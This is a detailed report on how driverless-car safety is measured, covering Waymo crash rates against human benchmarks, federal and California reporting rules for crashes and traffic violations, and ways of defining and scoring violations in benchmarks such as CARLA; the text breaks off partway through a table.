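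1. They collected 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged the duplicates, which left 977 incidents.
2. They removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or happened while a person was driving. Two more had unusable descriptions, leaving 736.
3. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the car. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, or all three discussed the case. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159.
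4. Of those 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo's cars, and 64 of these happened in driverless operation.

The third step is subjective, but the researchers checked it against signs of police involvement in the federal data. They found such signs in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. They also counted every "maybe" against the automated cars. They argue that better federal data would make this laborious screening unnecessary.

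The 68% reduction follows from four numbers:

- Waymo: 64 crashes ÷ 49.957 million miles = 1.28 per million
- Human drivers: 901,525 crashes ÷ 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million
- Reduction: 1 − (1.28 ÷ 4.06) = 68%

The confidence interval runs from 60% to 75%. Results for the individual cities vary much more:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
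|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.555 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

Pooling the cities barely affects this result, although it could have misled, because Waymo did about a third of its driving in San Francisco, where human drivers did only an eighth of theirs. Applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's miles in that city gives 192 expected crashes, and Waymo's 64 crashes are 67% fewer.

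The Austin figure rests on too few crashes to mean much. At the human rate, 555,000 miles would produce 1.9 crashes, and Waymo had 2. One fewer would have put its rate 48% below the human one, and one more would have put it 55% above. The 95% interval runs from 87% below the human rate to almost four times that rate. The data therefore don't show that Austin had a worse record than Phoenix. Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026, and the hub now shows 84% fewer injury crashes for the city.

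In San Francisco, the difference comes largely from the benchmark. The next table compares the human injury-crash rates per million miles that Waymo used with those that Teoh and colleagues used. The middle column removes Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, since IIHS didn't make one.

| City | Waymo's benchmark | Without the correction | IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
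| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

The two sources agree closely on Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's figure for San Francisco is more than three times as high as IIHS's. The most likely explanation is geography. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the dense city and Waymo weighted its benchmark to match. Waymo's approach is probably more accurate here, which would mean that the 35% is too low. But the 90% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports for San Francisco depends heavily on its location adjustment.

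Empty cars affect both comparisons. A human driver can always be hurt in a crash, but nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 IIHS crashes. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. Jang estimated that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human crashes in the share that injure someone. The estimate does not cover differences in the number of crashes. Waymo's best reply is the airbag comparison, since its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes are down by the same 82% as injury crashes.

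### Tesla's miles per collision

Tesla reports miles driven per collision for its driver-supervised system. This is the inverse of a crash rate, and it is harder to interpret. In an example from Waymo's methodology notes, one system drives 500,000 miles per crash against a benchmark of 250,000, and another drives a million against a benchmark of 750,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first system's crash rate is 50% below its benchmark, while the second's is only 25% below.

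The figure can vary widely with the definition of a collision. From the same driving, Waymo could claim about 1.5 million miles per injury crash, 3.4 million per crash with an airbag deployment, 20 million per crash with an airbag deployment in its own car, or 90 million per serious-injury crash. A Tesla figure and a Waymo figure are therefore comparable only if both use the same threshold. For a supervised system, the figure also depends on how the company counts crashes in which the driver takes over just before impact. Teoh and colleagues counted such crashes against the automation.

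Road mix matters just as much, because freeways have no junctions or pedestrians and so have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Owners can use a driver-assistance system on long freeway trips, so its miles per collision may look better than a city taxi's even if its software is worse. A fair comparison needs a benchmark with the same mix of roads. Waymo and IIHS both dealt with this by leaving freeways out.

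The greatest difference is the person in the driver's seat. When a driver brakes in time to correct the software's mistake, there is no collision and the mistake isn't counted. The crash count may be a fair measure of how safe the driver and software are together, but it is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone. The combination has its own weaknesses too, because supervising is monotonous and many drivers trust such systems too much, as IIHS points out. Waymo's rider-only miles have no driver to catch mistakes, although the cars can still request remote assistance.

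### How far the crash evidence goes

Waymo's injury crash rate would match that of human drivers only if the hub's benchmark were 5.6 times too high. None of the problems above comes close to causing an error that large on its own, but their combined effect might be larger, so a comparison that is deliberately harsh on Waymo is a useful check. This version counts every Waymo injury crash, however minor, but uses the IIHS rates for human drivers without correcting for unreported crashes or adjusting for location. At those rates, human drivers would have had about 378 injury crashes over Waymo's mileage up to June 2026 in the four cities that both sources cover. Waymo had about 175, or 54% fewer.

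The true reduction is probably much closer to Waymo's 82%, because the harsher comparison counts all of Waymo's injury crashes but only the human ones reported to police. Even the lower figure would be a large improvement. Waymo's cars have therefore had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on surface streets in these cities. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for other companies, or for cities where Waymo does not yet operate.

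## What is disclosed about traffic violations

Outsiders can check Waymo's crash figures because companies have to report crashes to the federal government and Waymo publishes its mileage. No federal rule requires similar reporting of traffic violations. To work out how often a driverless car breaks a particular rule, outsiders have to combine crash reports, police notices, recall filings, citations and company web pages, and these rarely show how many times the car was in a situation where the rule applied.

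### Federal crash reports

The SGO applies only to crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A vehicle that contributes to someone else's collision also counts as involved. A crash is reportable only if the automation was on at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. If a driverless car runs a red light and no crash results, the company does not have to report it under the order.

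But even very gentle contact can count as a crash. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported crashes, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. The federal database therefore includes many collisions that probably left only a scratch or a dent.

A company has five calendar days to report a crash after learning that someone died or went to hospital, that an airbag deployed, that a driverless car's crash required a tow truck, or that a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It reports less serious crashes by the middle of the following month. A news story or customer complaint counts as learning of a crash, even if the company hasn't verified it. Failing to report can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

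These rules took effect on 16 June 2025 and are looser than the previous version:

| Driverless crashes | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| Vulnerable road user | Any involvement, within one day | Only if a vehicle struck the person, within five days |
| Other crashes | All of them, monthly | Monthly, if damage exceeds $1,000 or the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something |
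| Month with no crashes | A report saying so | No report |
| One crash, several companies | A report from each | Usually one report |

NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), a filing that seeks to extend the reporting for three years, gives the agency's reasons for the amendment. Companies had complained that the one-day deadline kept staff on call through weekends and holidays and made mistakes more likely, while NHTSA often took several days to follow up. The agency estimates that reporting now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, 39% less than before. The amendment ended public reporting of some minor crashes, but the public lost no information about violations without a crash, because the earlier versions did not cover those either.

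IIHS points out that companies still do not have to report their mileage, or whether a person was at the wheel for it. Its president, David Harkey, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". IIHS also had to merge duplicate reports, which should be less of a problem now that one report per crash is usually enough. NHTSA acknowledges on its crash data page that companies have sometimes labelled Level 2 systems as ADS, and the reverse, and it is working with them on corrections. IIHS was writing about crash rates, but violation rates are even harder to calculate because the SGO data include neither violations nor mileage.

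Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three fields of a crash report confidential: the automation version, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed for), and the narrative. NHTSA does not accept such requests for the rest of the form, since police and public crash databases already release that kind of information. The version and the narrative are the fields most likely to expose a systematic violation. A narrative might show that the car had just entered a closed lane, and the version would help show whether such crashes began with a particular release.

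*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had redacted 99.9% of the narratives in its reports on driver-assistance crashes, and the other two fields it can withhold on virtually all of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. These are Level 2 crashes, so they reveal little about driverless Teslas, but the redactions show how much a company can keep from the public. Lambert's website, Electrek, is trying to identify the fatal crashes by matching the remaining fields, such as the city, month, speed and time, with local news, which can only work for incidents that reporters covered.

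### What California collects

California asks for more than the federal government does. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits companies need to test and deploy automated vehicles in the state, adopted new rules in April 2026. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) summarises them.

The rules abolish disengagement reports, in which companies testing automated vehicles had listed every time the automation switched off, including when a test driver took over as a precaution. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, these reports offered no meaningful insight into safety. The replacement covers only takeovers that follow a malfunction or degradation of the system. That is a better measure of reliability, but it could miss violations. If a test driver takes over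 because the car is about to pass a stopped school bus, and the software is working as designed, the company could argue that it has no malfunction to report. The DMV did not require the old reports for vehicles operating under a deployment permit, so they would not have captured violations by Waymo's commercial service either.

A company with a deployment permit for driverless cars now has to send the DMV the following records, under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*:

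| Record | When | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | On the SGO's deadlines | The full federal report |
| Mileage | Quarterly | Miles each vehicle drove in autonomous mode |
| Immobilisations | Quarterly | Stranded vehicles, with the time and location |
| Police notices | Within 72 hours, or 24 if urgent | The alleged violation, with the time, location and plate |
| Recall reports | Same day as NHTSA | A copy of the federal filing |

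If the federal government rescinds the SGO, companies must still report crashes to California under the June 2025 requirements. The mileage rule also closes the gap that IIHS complained about, at least for the DMV. If the DMV published the mileage, anyone could calculate each company's crash rate in the state, but the rules do not require it to publish the mileage, the immobilisations or the notices.

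When the DMV learns of a violation, including from the press or an online video, it can ask for far more detail. It can make the company identify all incidents of the same type and supply their locations, the software version and any steps taken to prevent a repeat. An evaluator would need much the same information to decide whether a violation is systematic. Here too, the rules contain no provision on publishing the answers.

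In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways over "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The restriction took effect on 11 November, and the DMV announced it on the 17th. Three of the cars had entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt there and nothing collided, which means it had no crash to report under the SGO. The federal crash data could easily have missed the recurring incursions. Paoletto reports that the department described two recent incidents but did not say how many incursions there had been.

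### Police notices under AB 1777

A traffic ticket normally goes to the driver, and a driverless car has none. California's legislature addressed this in 2024 with a law known as AB 1777. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to the manufacturer, as follows:

1. An officer observes what appears to be a breach of the state's vehicle code or a local traffic ordinance.
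2. The officer writes down the alleged violation, the date, time and location, and the licence plate, and confirms that the automation was on.
3. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company representative. Without a stop, the officer sends copies to the company and the DMV within 72 hours.
4. The company submits the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. If the officer has marked it for priority review because the car's behaviour seemed dangerous, the limit is 24 hours.
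5. The DMV reviews the incident. It can require sensor data, audio and video, and it decides whether the company has to fix anything.

California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) warns that a company could lose its permit if it fails to forward a notice of noncompliance. The notice of noncompliance carries no fine under these rules. Its purpose is to get the software changed, since "the manufacturer is the entity responsible for correcting the behavior", as a DMV spokesman said in the Miami Herald.

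Every notice names the rule that the car allegedly broke, so the DMV could publish a count for each type of violation with little effort. The regulations do not require one, and no tally of the notices since July seems to be public. Such a table would be useful for spotting repeated violations, but it would not provide a violation rate. The expected number of notices is a product:

notices = opportunities × violation rate × share of violations that lead to a notice

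Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 stopped school buses and receives 20 notices for passing them. The cars may have passed 2% of the buses, with police catching one violation in ten, or 20%, with police catching one in a hundred. Knowing the company's mileage does not help determine which rate is correct.

The share of violations involving school buses that leads to a notice could be very small. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded the violations, and the bus drivers had not reported any. California's rule refers to an officer who "observes" the violation, and it is unclear whether watching a recording would qualify. If it does not, a Californian school district could collect similar footage without any notice reaching the DMV.

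### Blocked emergency vehicles

A driverless car can also do harm by stopping in front of an ambulance, which delays the patient's treatment. Because the car hits nothing, the company does not have to report the delay as a crash, no matter how badly it harms the patient.

San Francisco faced the wider problem of stranded cars early. A California State Assembly document quotes the city's account that unplanned stops blocked traffic lanes for minutes to hours. The city believed it knew of only a fraction of these stops. Most reports came from late at night, when few people were about, and many witnesses would not think to call 911 about a stationary car. The reported stops were concentrated in places such as downtown streets and bus routes, where a blocked lane is likely to delay more people.

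In July 2026, NHTSA told robotaxi companies to keep their vehicles from obstructing first responders and gave them until the end of the month to make changes, according to KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). The warning puts pressure on the companies, but it does not require them to report obstructions. Under the SGO's definition, an obstruction without an impact still does not count as a crash.

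California's rules deal with emergencies in more detail. Since July 2026, companies seeking a deployment permit for driverless cars have had to certify that:

- staff will answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds
- emergency responders can speak to remote staff through the car
- remote staff can immobilise the car, move it as a responder directs, or let the responder move it

An emergency official can also declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

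The quarterly immobilisation reports should include some of the blockages, but they may omit short ones because the DMV's definition involves manual intervention. A car that holds up a fire engine for three minutes and then drives off by itself might not count, although the delay could matter a great deal.

Moon (2026) reported in October, in *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders*, that another California rule will penalise companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes. Penalties could leave an official record of the worst cases. However, many dangerous delays in a fire or a cardiac arrest would be shorter than 30 minutes. An evaluator would want to know how often the cars met an emergency vehicle on a call, how often they got in its way and for how long, but none of these rules requires companies to publish those figures.

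### Recalls, investigations and petitions

Recall filings give the most detailed public accounts of particular violations. A company has to file one when it concludes that its vehicles have a safety defect, even if nobody has crashed. Waymo's school bus filing listed the faulty behaviour, the software release behind it, the number of cars affected and 12 citations. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 3,900 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026).

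However, a filing appears only after the company or NHTSA decides that a defect exists, so a recurring violation that neither treats as a defect does not lead to a filing. The company also decides which incidents to count as part of the fault. To calculate a rate, readers would need the number of opportunities for a violation, which Waymo's school bus filing did not include.

NHTSA can demand such numbers in a defect investigation, but the public may see only the questions. The agency's letter asking Waymo how many stopped school buses its cars had encountered is public, but the answer does not appear to be. NHTSA later withheld even the number of incidents.

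Members of the public can petition NHTSA to investigate a repeated violation. Federal law gives the agency 120 days to grant or deny the petition, and it must publish its reasons for a denial. A petition cannot force the company to release its data, and the petitioner has to gather the initial evidence without them.

### Citations and other local records

Local authorities sometimes hold better evidence of violations than federal ones, because their records list the rule, the place and the time. Anyone can see some of these records, but others have to be requested. For example, Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) used data the outlet had obtained from San Francisco's transport agency.

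Streetsblog NYC (2026) used licence plates to track camera-issued tickets for individual Waymo cars in New York. One car had collected nine speeding tickets in about five weeks. Another had three speeding tickets, one for a red light and two for bus lanes. The federal crash data lack this kind of breakdown. But people were driving these cars, because Waymo's testing permits had expired and human drivers had taken over on 1 April. Cameras photograph the plate, so the tickets don't show whether the software or a person was in control. A reader who didn't know when the permits expired could easily have blamed Waymo's software for a human driver's speeding.

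Local records also depend heavily on where a city puts its cameras and what they detect. A red-light camera will not catch a car entering a construction zone. Citations also do not include mileage. Dividing them by Waymo's published miles for the city would give a rate per mile, but that rate would change whenever the city added cameras, even if the cars drove the same way.

### What the companies volunteer

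Waymo discloses more than its competitors. In a statement published on Waymo's Safety Impact Hub, David Zuby, IIHS's chief research officer, praised the hub's openness and said he hoped other companies would follow. But the hub's comparisons cover crashes, not traffic violations.

The table compares the information available for Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The mileage entries for Tesla and Zoox are based on IIHS's July 2026 findings.

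| Company | Driverless miles | Crashes | Violations by type | Opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million up to June 2026, by city | Federal reports, and its own comparison by crash type | No regular figures; some incidents in recall filings | No regular figures; "thousands" of school bus encounters a week |
| Tesla | Not volunteered; miles per collision for its driver-supervised system | Federal reports, with nearly all driver-assistance narratives redacted | No regular figures | No regular figures |
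| Zoox | Not volunteered | Federal reports | No regular figures | No regular figures |

Without Zoox's mileage, outsiders can't tell from its crash count whether its vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers. IIHS found 10 Zoox crashes between 2021 and 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police. If Zoox's vehicles drove one million miles in that time, the rate was 10 per million miles, well above the human rate of about 4 in the cities IIHS studied. If they drove five million, the rate was 2, or about half the human rate.

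Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate but not its violation rate. For example, they cannot work out what share of stopped school buses its cars pass illegally.

### The argument over confidentiality

The companies' most obvious reason for secrecy is competition. US law protects confidential business information, and the software version plausibly qualifies. A rival that knew the version involved in every crash or violation could track how well each release performs, and perhaps infer what the developers changed.

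Companies also object that reporting takes work and could produce misleading numbers. Commenters on California's rules argued that disengagement reports forced them to log large numbers of routine events that had nothing to do with safety, and the DMV agreed. A raw count of violations could have a similar flaw. Crossing a solid line to get around a fallen cyclist is technically a violation, but few people would want the car to stay in its lane. California allows for such cases by requiring companies to certify that their systems comply with traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of occupants or other road users.

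A company that searches its own data thoroughly will find more violations than one that waits for police to call. Waymo, for example, used its own monitoring to find the first event it attributed to the school bus fault. If the public compared companies by the number of violations each admitted, the most careful company might look the worst, and the others would have an incentive not to search their data.

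These concerns are reasonable, but they do not justify withholding everything. NHTSA's argument for publishing most of the crash form also applies to many violations. They happen on public roads, in front of witnesses and cameras, so the fact that one occurred is hardly a trade secret. Four large carmakers also leave their crash narratives almost entirely readable, which suggests the commercial risk is tolerable. A regulator could reduce the incentive to leave violations unrecorded by setting one definition for every company and auditing the counts, much as companies already face possible penalties under the SGO for incomplete crash reports.

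The conflict is hardest to resolve for software versions, because disclosing them could help a competitor but would also help an outside researcher trace a repeated violation to a particular release. A reasonable compromise is to give the version to the regulator and keep it out of the public file. California's information requests already allow for disclosure to the regulator.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for totals. Publishing how many stopped school buses a fleet encountered in a quarter, and how many it passed illegally, would reveal almost nothing about how the software works. Waymo has also said publicly that its cars handle school buses better than human drivers do, which weakens any argument that the figures behind that comparison are too sensitive to publish.

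## Sorting driving behaviour by violation type

A published total is useful only if everyone counts the same thing. One police force might record "failure to yield" both for a car that cut off a cyclist and for one that delayed an ambulance, while a company might file the two cases under different headings. To compare such records, an evaluator has to define each violation class before counting.

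### From a legal rule to a class

A workable definition has four parts: what triggers the rule, what the rule requires, its exceptions, and the evidence needed to decide a case. The table shows these parts for the rule on stopped school buses in section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code, which Austin's school district cited against Waymo.

| Part | Stopped school bus in Texas |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A bus has stopped on the road to pick up or drop off students, its visual signals are on, and a car approaches from either direction |
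| Required action | Stop before reaching the bus, and wait until it moves off, its driver waves the car on, or the signals go off |
| Exceptions | The bus is on the other side of a divided road, or in a loading zone on a controlled-access highway where pedestrians may not cross |
| Evidence | The positions of car and bus over time, the state of the signals, any gesture by the bus driver, and the road layout |

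The exceptions need as much care as the main rule, and a national count needs a separate list of them for each state. In Texas, for example, a left-turn lane between the two directions of traffic does not make a road divided, so a car facing the bus across that lane still has to stop.

Getting enough evidence is often the hardest part. A camera on the bus films the signals and the passing car but may miss the driver's wave. The car's own log gives its position precisely but is a poor source for the trigger, because if the software fails to recognise the bus or its signals, the log may contain no encounter and the violation is not counted. Evidence of the trigger should come from an independent source where possible, such as the bus's own record of its location and signals. Cases with too little evidence belong in a separate "undetermined" column, because counting them as compliance would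 make the fleet look better than the evidence supports.

### The school bus rule as a condition over time

A single photograph can't show whether a car obeyed this rule, since a car that stops correctly may drive on five seconds later. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true at which moments and in what order. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as effective for narrow tasks, but laborious to set up and costly to maintain when laws change.

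For the school bus rule, the computer needs three true-or-false values at every moment:

- **trigger**: the bus has stopped with its signals on, no exception applies, and the approaching car still has room to stop
- **zone**: some part of the car is beside the bus or in the strip in front of it where students cross
- **release**: the bus moves, its driver waves the car on, or the signals go off

The rule then fits on one line:

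G (trigger → (¬zone W release))

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if so, then", ¬ means "not", and W means "until, if that ever happens". Together they mean that whenever the trigger is true, the car must stay out of the zone until there is a release. The zone has to cover the road in front of the bus as well as the lanes beside it. Otherwise, the check could miss a car that turns out of a side street and crosses in front of the bus, as one did in Atlanta. The condition is slightly more lenient than the Texas law, which also forbids a stopped car from creeping forward outside the zone.

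"Room to stop" is an addition by the evaluator, to avoid blaming a car for signals that came on when it was three metres away. The usual estimate is

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), a car needs about 32 metres to stop, assuming a half-second reaction time and moderate braking of 3.5 metres per second squared. If the car was speeding, the calculation should use the speed limit, because otherwise speeding would excuse the violation.

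An invented log shows the check at work:

| Time | Signals | Distance to zone | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | On | 60 m | 13 m/s | Trigger true, so the car must stay out |
| 9 s | On | 5 m | 0 m/s | Complying |
| 13 s | On | 3 m | 1.5 m/s | Still complying under this condition |
| 15 s | On | 0 m | 1.5 m/s | Violation |
| 24 s | Off | Past the bus | 10 m/s | Release, too late |

A test that checked only whether the car had stopped would miss this violation. The checker also has to merge repeated detections, because in a log with ten readings a second it would otherwise flag the same violation dozens of times. *VehicleArena* (2026), a simulated city for testing driving software, groups repeated detections into events before deducting points.

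It helps to run a new checker on ordinary human driving first. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) uses 25 machine-checkable rules, each with one test for whether it applies and another for whether the car broke it. Some of these rules flagged violations at high rates even in replays of expert driving. The paper's compliance scores are also diluted in the way per-mile rates are, because a rule that rarely applies "scores high almost automatically".

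### How fine the classes should be

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) sorts its simulated tests for 34 traffic signs into 29 types, in four groups: priority, speed, obstacles and routing. Three of the signs only end a restriction, such as a speed limit, so the benchmark pairs each with the rule it ends. Three others mark side roads of different shapes but have the same legal effect, so it treats them as one class.

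Their results show that a high overall compliance rate can hide frequent violations in particular situations. One system, which they had trained on correct responses to the signs, obeyed the sign in 96.6% of all tests but in only about 81% of those at crosswalks and roundabouts. These two types made up 7% of the tests but 36% of the violations.

Very fine classes cause the opposite problem, with too few violations in each to reveal a pattern. Jian and colleagues described 5,897 Chinese traffic scenarios by their legally relevant features and found 896 different combinations. If a fleet's 50 known violations were spread over 896 classes, most would have none and few would have more than one.

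A sensible compromise is to count violations in moderately broad classes and label each case with the details. "Passing a stopped school bus" works as a class because the law requires the same action every time and the same people are at risk. Labels can record whether the car came from the front, from behind or from a side street, whether it stopped first, and which software it was running, so an evaluator can regroup the cases later without going back to the video. The main classes should still be fixed in advance, since anyone who tries enough groupings will eventually find one that looks alarming by chance.

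### Ranking the classes and excusing breaches

A plain count gives failing to signal the same weight as illegally passing a school bus, so the classes also need a ranking by possible harm. Existing rankings can look odd. In *VehicleArena*, every drive starts with 100 points, and running a red light reduces the score to zero. The penalty for entering a closed road is 10 points, the same as for changing lanes without signalling and half the penalty for speeding for five seconds. Ten points may be fair if the closed road is empty, but it is too small a penalty if a road crew is working there.

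It seems better to rank each class of violation by who could be hit and how badly a collision at normal speed would hurt them. Passing a stopped school bus would then rank near the top because it puts children on foot at risk, even though nearly all passes end harmlessly. The ranking should appear beside the counts and not be multiplied into them, so that readers who disagree with it can still use the counts.

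Some breaches are also the right thing to do. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OVPD*, a dataset from a Chinese driving competition, describe a test in which a broken-down vehicle blocks the right-turn lane, and a car may have to break a rule to complete its route. Counting that as an ordinary violation would reward a car that waits behind the wreck forever. Deleting it would let a company excuse too much. A third category, "justified breach", avoids both problems if the conditions are strict. For crossing a solid line, they might be:

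1. Something really blocked the lane, and was not just a queue at a traffic light.
2. The car could not get past within its lane, and waiting briefly would not have helped.
3. The lane it moved into was clear.
4. It returned as soon as it safely could.

Someone other than the developer should apply these tests, and the published table should still include the number of justified breaches. A car that often crosses solid lines for justifiable reasons may be choosing poor routes. Almost no school bus breaches should count as justified, because waiting usually only delays the car.

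### Twenty systems in a Chinese competition

Writing four-part definitions for a whole traffic code is slow, and Jian and colleagues tried to automate much of it with a language model. They took four national Chinese traffic laws and one national standard, and split them into 310 provisions that each describe one situation. Their system then worked in three steps:

1. It matched each provision to the features of the road scenes where it applies, using a list of 227 features such as "T-intersection".
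2. For a given scene, it retrieved every provision whose conditions the scene met in full.
3. It sorted the resulting requirements into mandatory ones (what a car must do) and prohibitive ones (what it must not do), from wording such as "should" and "not allowed".

Without extra training, the language model found 96% of the correct trigger features, but only 19% of the features it proposed were correct. It tended to link any provision that mentioned traffic lights to intersections and crosswalks, whether or not the law did. Triggers that broad would cause lawful driving to be counted as violations. Training a short prompt for each feature raised the share of correct proposals to 76%, and the model still found almost as many of the correct features.

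The team also compared the final requirements with versions that people had derived by hand, scoring how well the words matched on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained system scored 0.73 for mandatory requirements and 0.77 for prohibitive ones, while the alternatives scored at most 0.36 and 0.39. The untrained model scored only 0.23 and 0.15, although it had done well on driving-licence questions. Even the trained system makes enough errors that a lawyer should check its output before anyone uses it to judge a fleet.

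Jian and colleagues then turned the requirements into an onboard monitor for a national competition. Twenty automated driving systems from research institutions drove real cars through 15 urban scenarios, while a computer added virtual traffic. The monitor received data on the movements of the car and the virtual road users and flagged breaches as they happened. Experts verified the results.

| Type of violation | What it included | Systems that committed it |
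|---|---|---|
| Failure to yield | To emergency vehicles, to oncoming traffic at junctions without signals, or to pedestrians at marked crosswalks | More than half |
| Illegal manoeuvres across lane markings | Crossing double yellow lines, changing lanes across a solid white line, or straddling a dashed line for too long | 85% (17 of 20) |

Each figure is the share of systems that committed a violation at least once, so a system that straddled a line once counts the same as one that did so in every scenario. The organisers also chose road layouts and traffic that were likely to provoke violations, and the entrants were research systems, so the figures are weak evidence of how commercial robotaxis drive on an average day. Both rows also combine violations of differing severity, since crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic is far more dangerous than drifting over a dashed one.

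Seventeen separately built systems had trouble with lane markings. Based on the failures to yield, Jian and colleagues suspect that many systems represent other road users as physical objects to avoid, without representing who has priority. That would explain why a car avoids hitting a pedestrian but doesn't let the pedestrian go first. The competition did not test this explanation directly.

A combined score could easily have hidden the problem. Zhang and colleagues give the scoring formula for the 2025 OnSite challenge, apparently the same event, since it also had 20 teams and 15 scenarios:

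score = √efficiency × (0.5 × safety + 0.3 × comfort + 0.1 × rule compliance + 0.1 × coordination with traffic)

If all parts of the score use the same scale, a team with zero for rule compliance and full marks elsewhere would still get 90% of the maximum score. Comfort counts three times as much as rule compliance. The organisers publish separate results for each part, so readers can still see when a team scores poorly on rule compliance.

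### How CARLA's driving score multiplies penalties

CARLA is an open driving simulator, and its Leaderboard ranks driving systems on set routes. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, the driving score for a route is the percentage completed multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction:

driving score = % of route completed × 0.50^(pedestrian collisions) × 0.60^(vehicle collisions) × 0.65^(collisions with fixed objects) × 0.70^(red lights run) × 0.80^(stop signs run)

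A system that finishes the route but runs two red lights therefore gets 100 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 49. The Leaderboard averages these scores over all routes. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaced the multiplication with a sum:

penalty factor = 1 ÷ (1 + sum of (severity weight × number of infractions))

The weights are 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.40 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. The table applies both formulas to completed routes.

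| Infractions on the route | Version 1.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian collision | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Two red lights | 49.0 | 55.6 |
| Three stop signs | 51.2 | 57.1 |
| One red light and one stop sign | 56.0 | 60.6 |
| Ten stop signs | 10.7 | 28.6 |

A score of about 50 under the old formula could mean that the system hit a pedestrian, ran two red lights or ran three stop signs. The new formula separates these cases a little more, but neither version lets a reader infer the fault from a single score. The Leaderboard's output also lists each infraction by type, which is much more useful for finding a repeated violation.

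CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 because developers had found that they could score higher by stopping early. Suppose a system would run six evenly spaced red lights over a full route. Under the old formula, it would score 11.8 for finishing but 17.2 for stopping halfway, after running three. Under the new formula, it would score 29.4 for finishing and 22.7 for stopping halfway. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) also point out that the old score could fall as a car completed more of a long route, even if it drove no worse.

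A driving score also depends on what is penalised. Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, has two scoring protocols. One multiplies the score by 0.70 for driving too slowly, the same factor as for running a red light. The other reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that one model scored 65.89 under the first protocol and 73.86 under the second.

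### Red lights and stop signs

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested four driving systems on four sets of routes under the Leaderboard 1.0 rules. All four systems use neural networks to turn camera or other sensor data into a driving path or commands. InterFuser had the highest driving score on every set, and Transfuser had the second highest. The ranking changes when violations are separated by type. The scores and stop-sign rates below come from the Town05 Long set, and the red-light figures cover all four sets.

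| System | Driving score | Red lights run per km | Stop signs run per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 57.6 | 0.11 to 0.69 | 0 |
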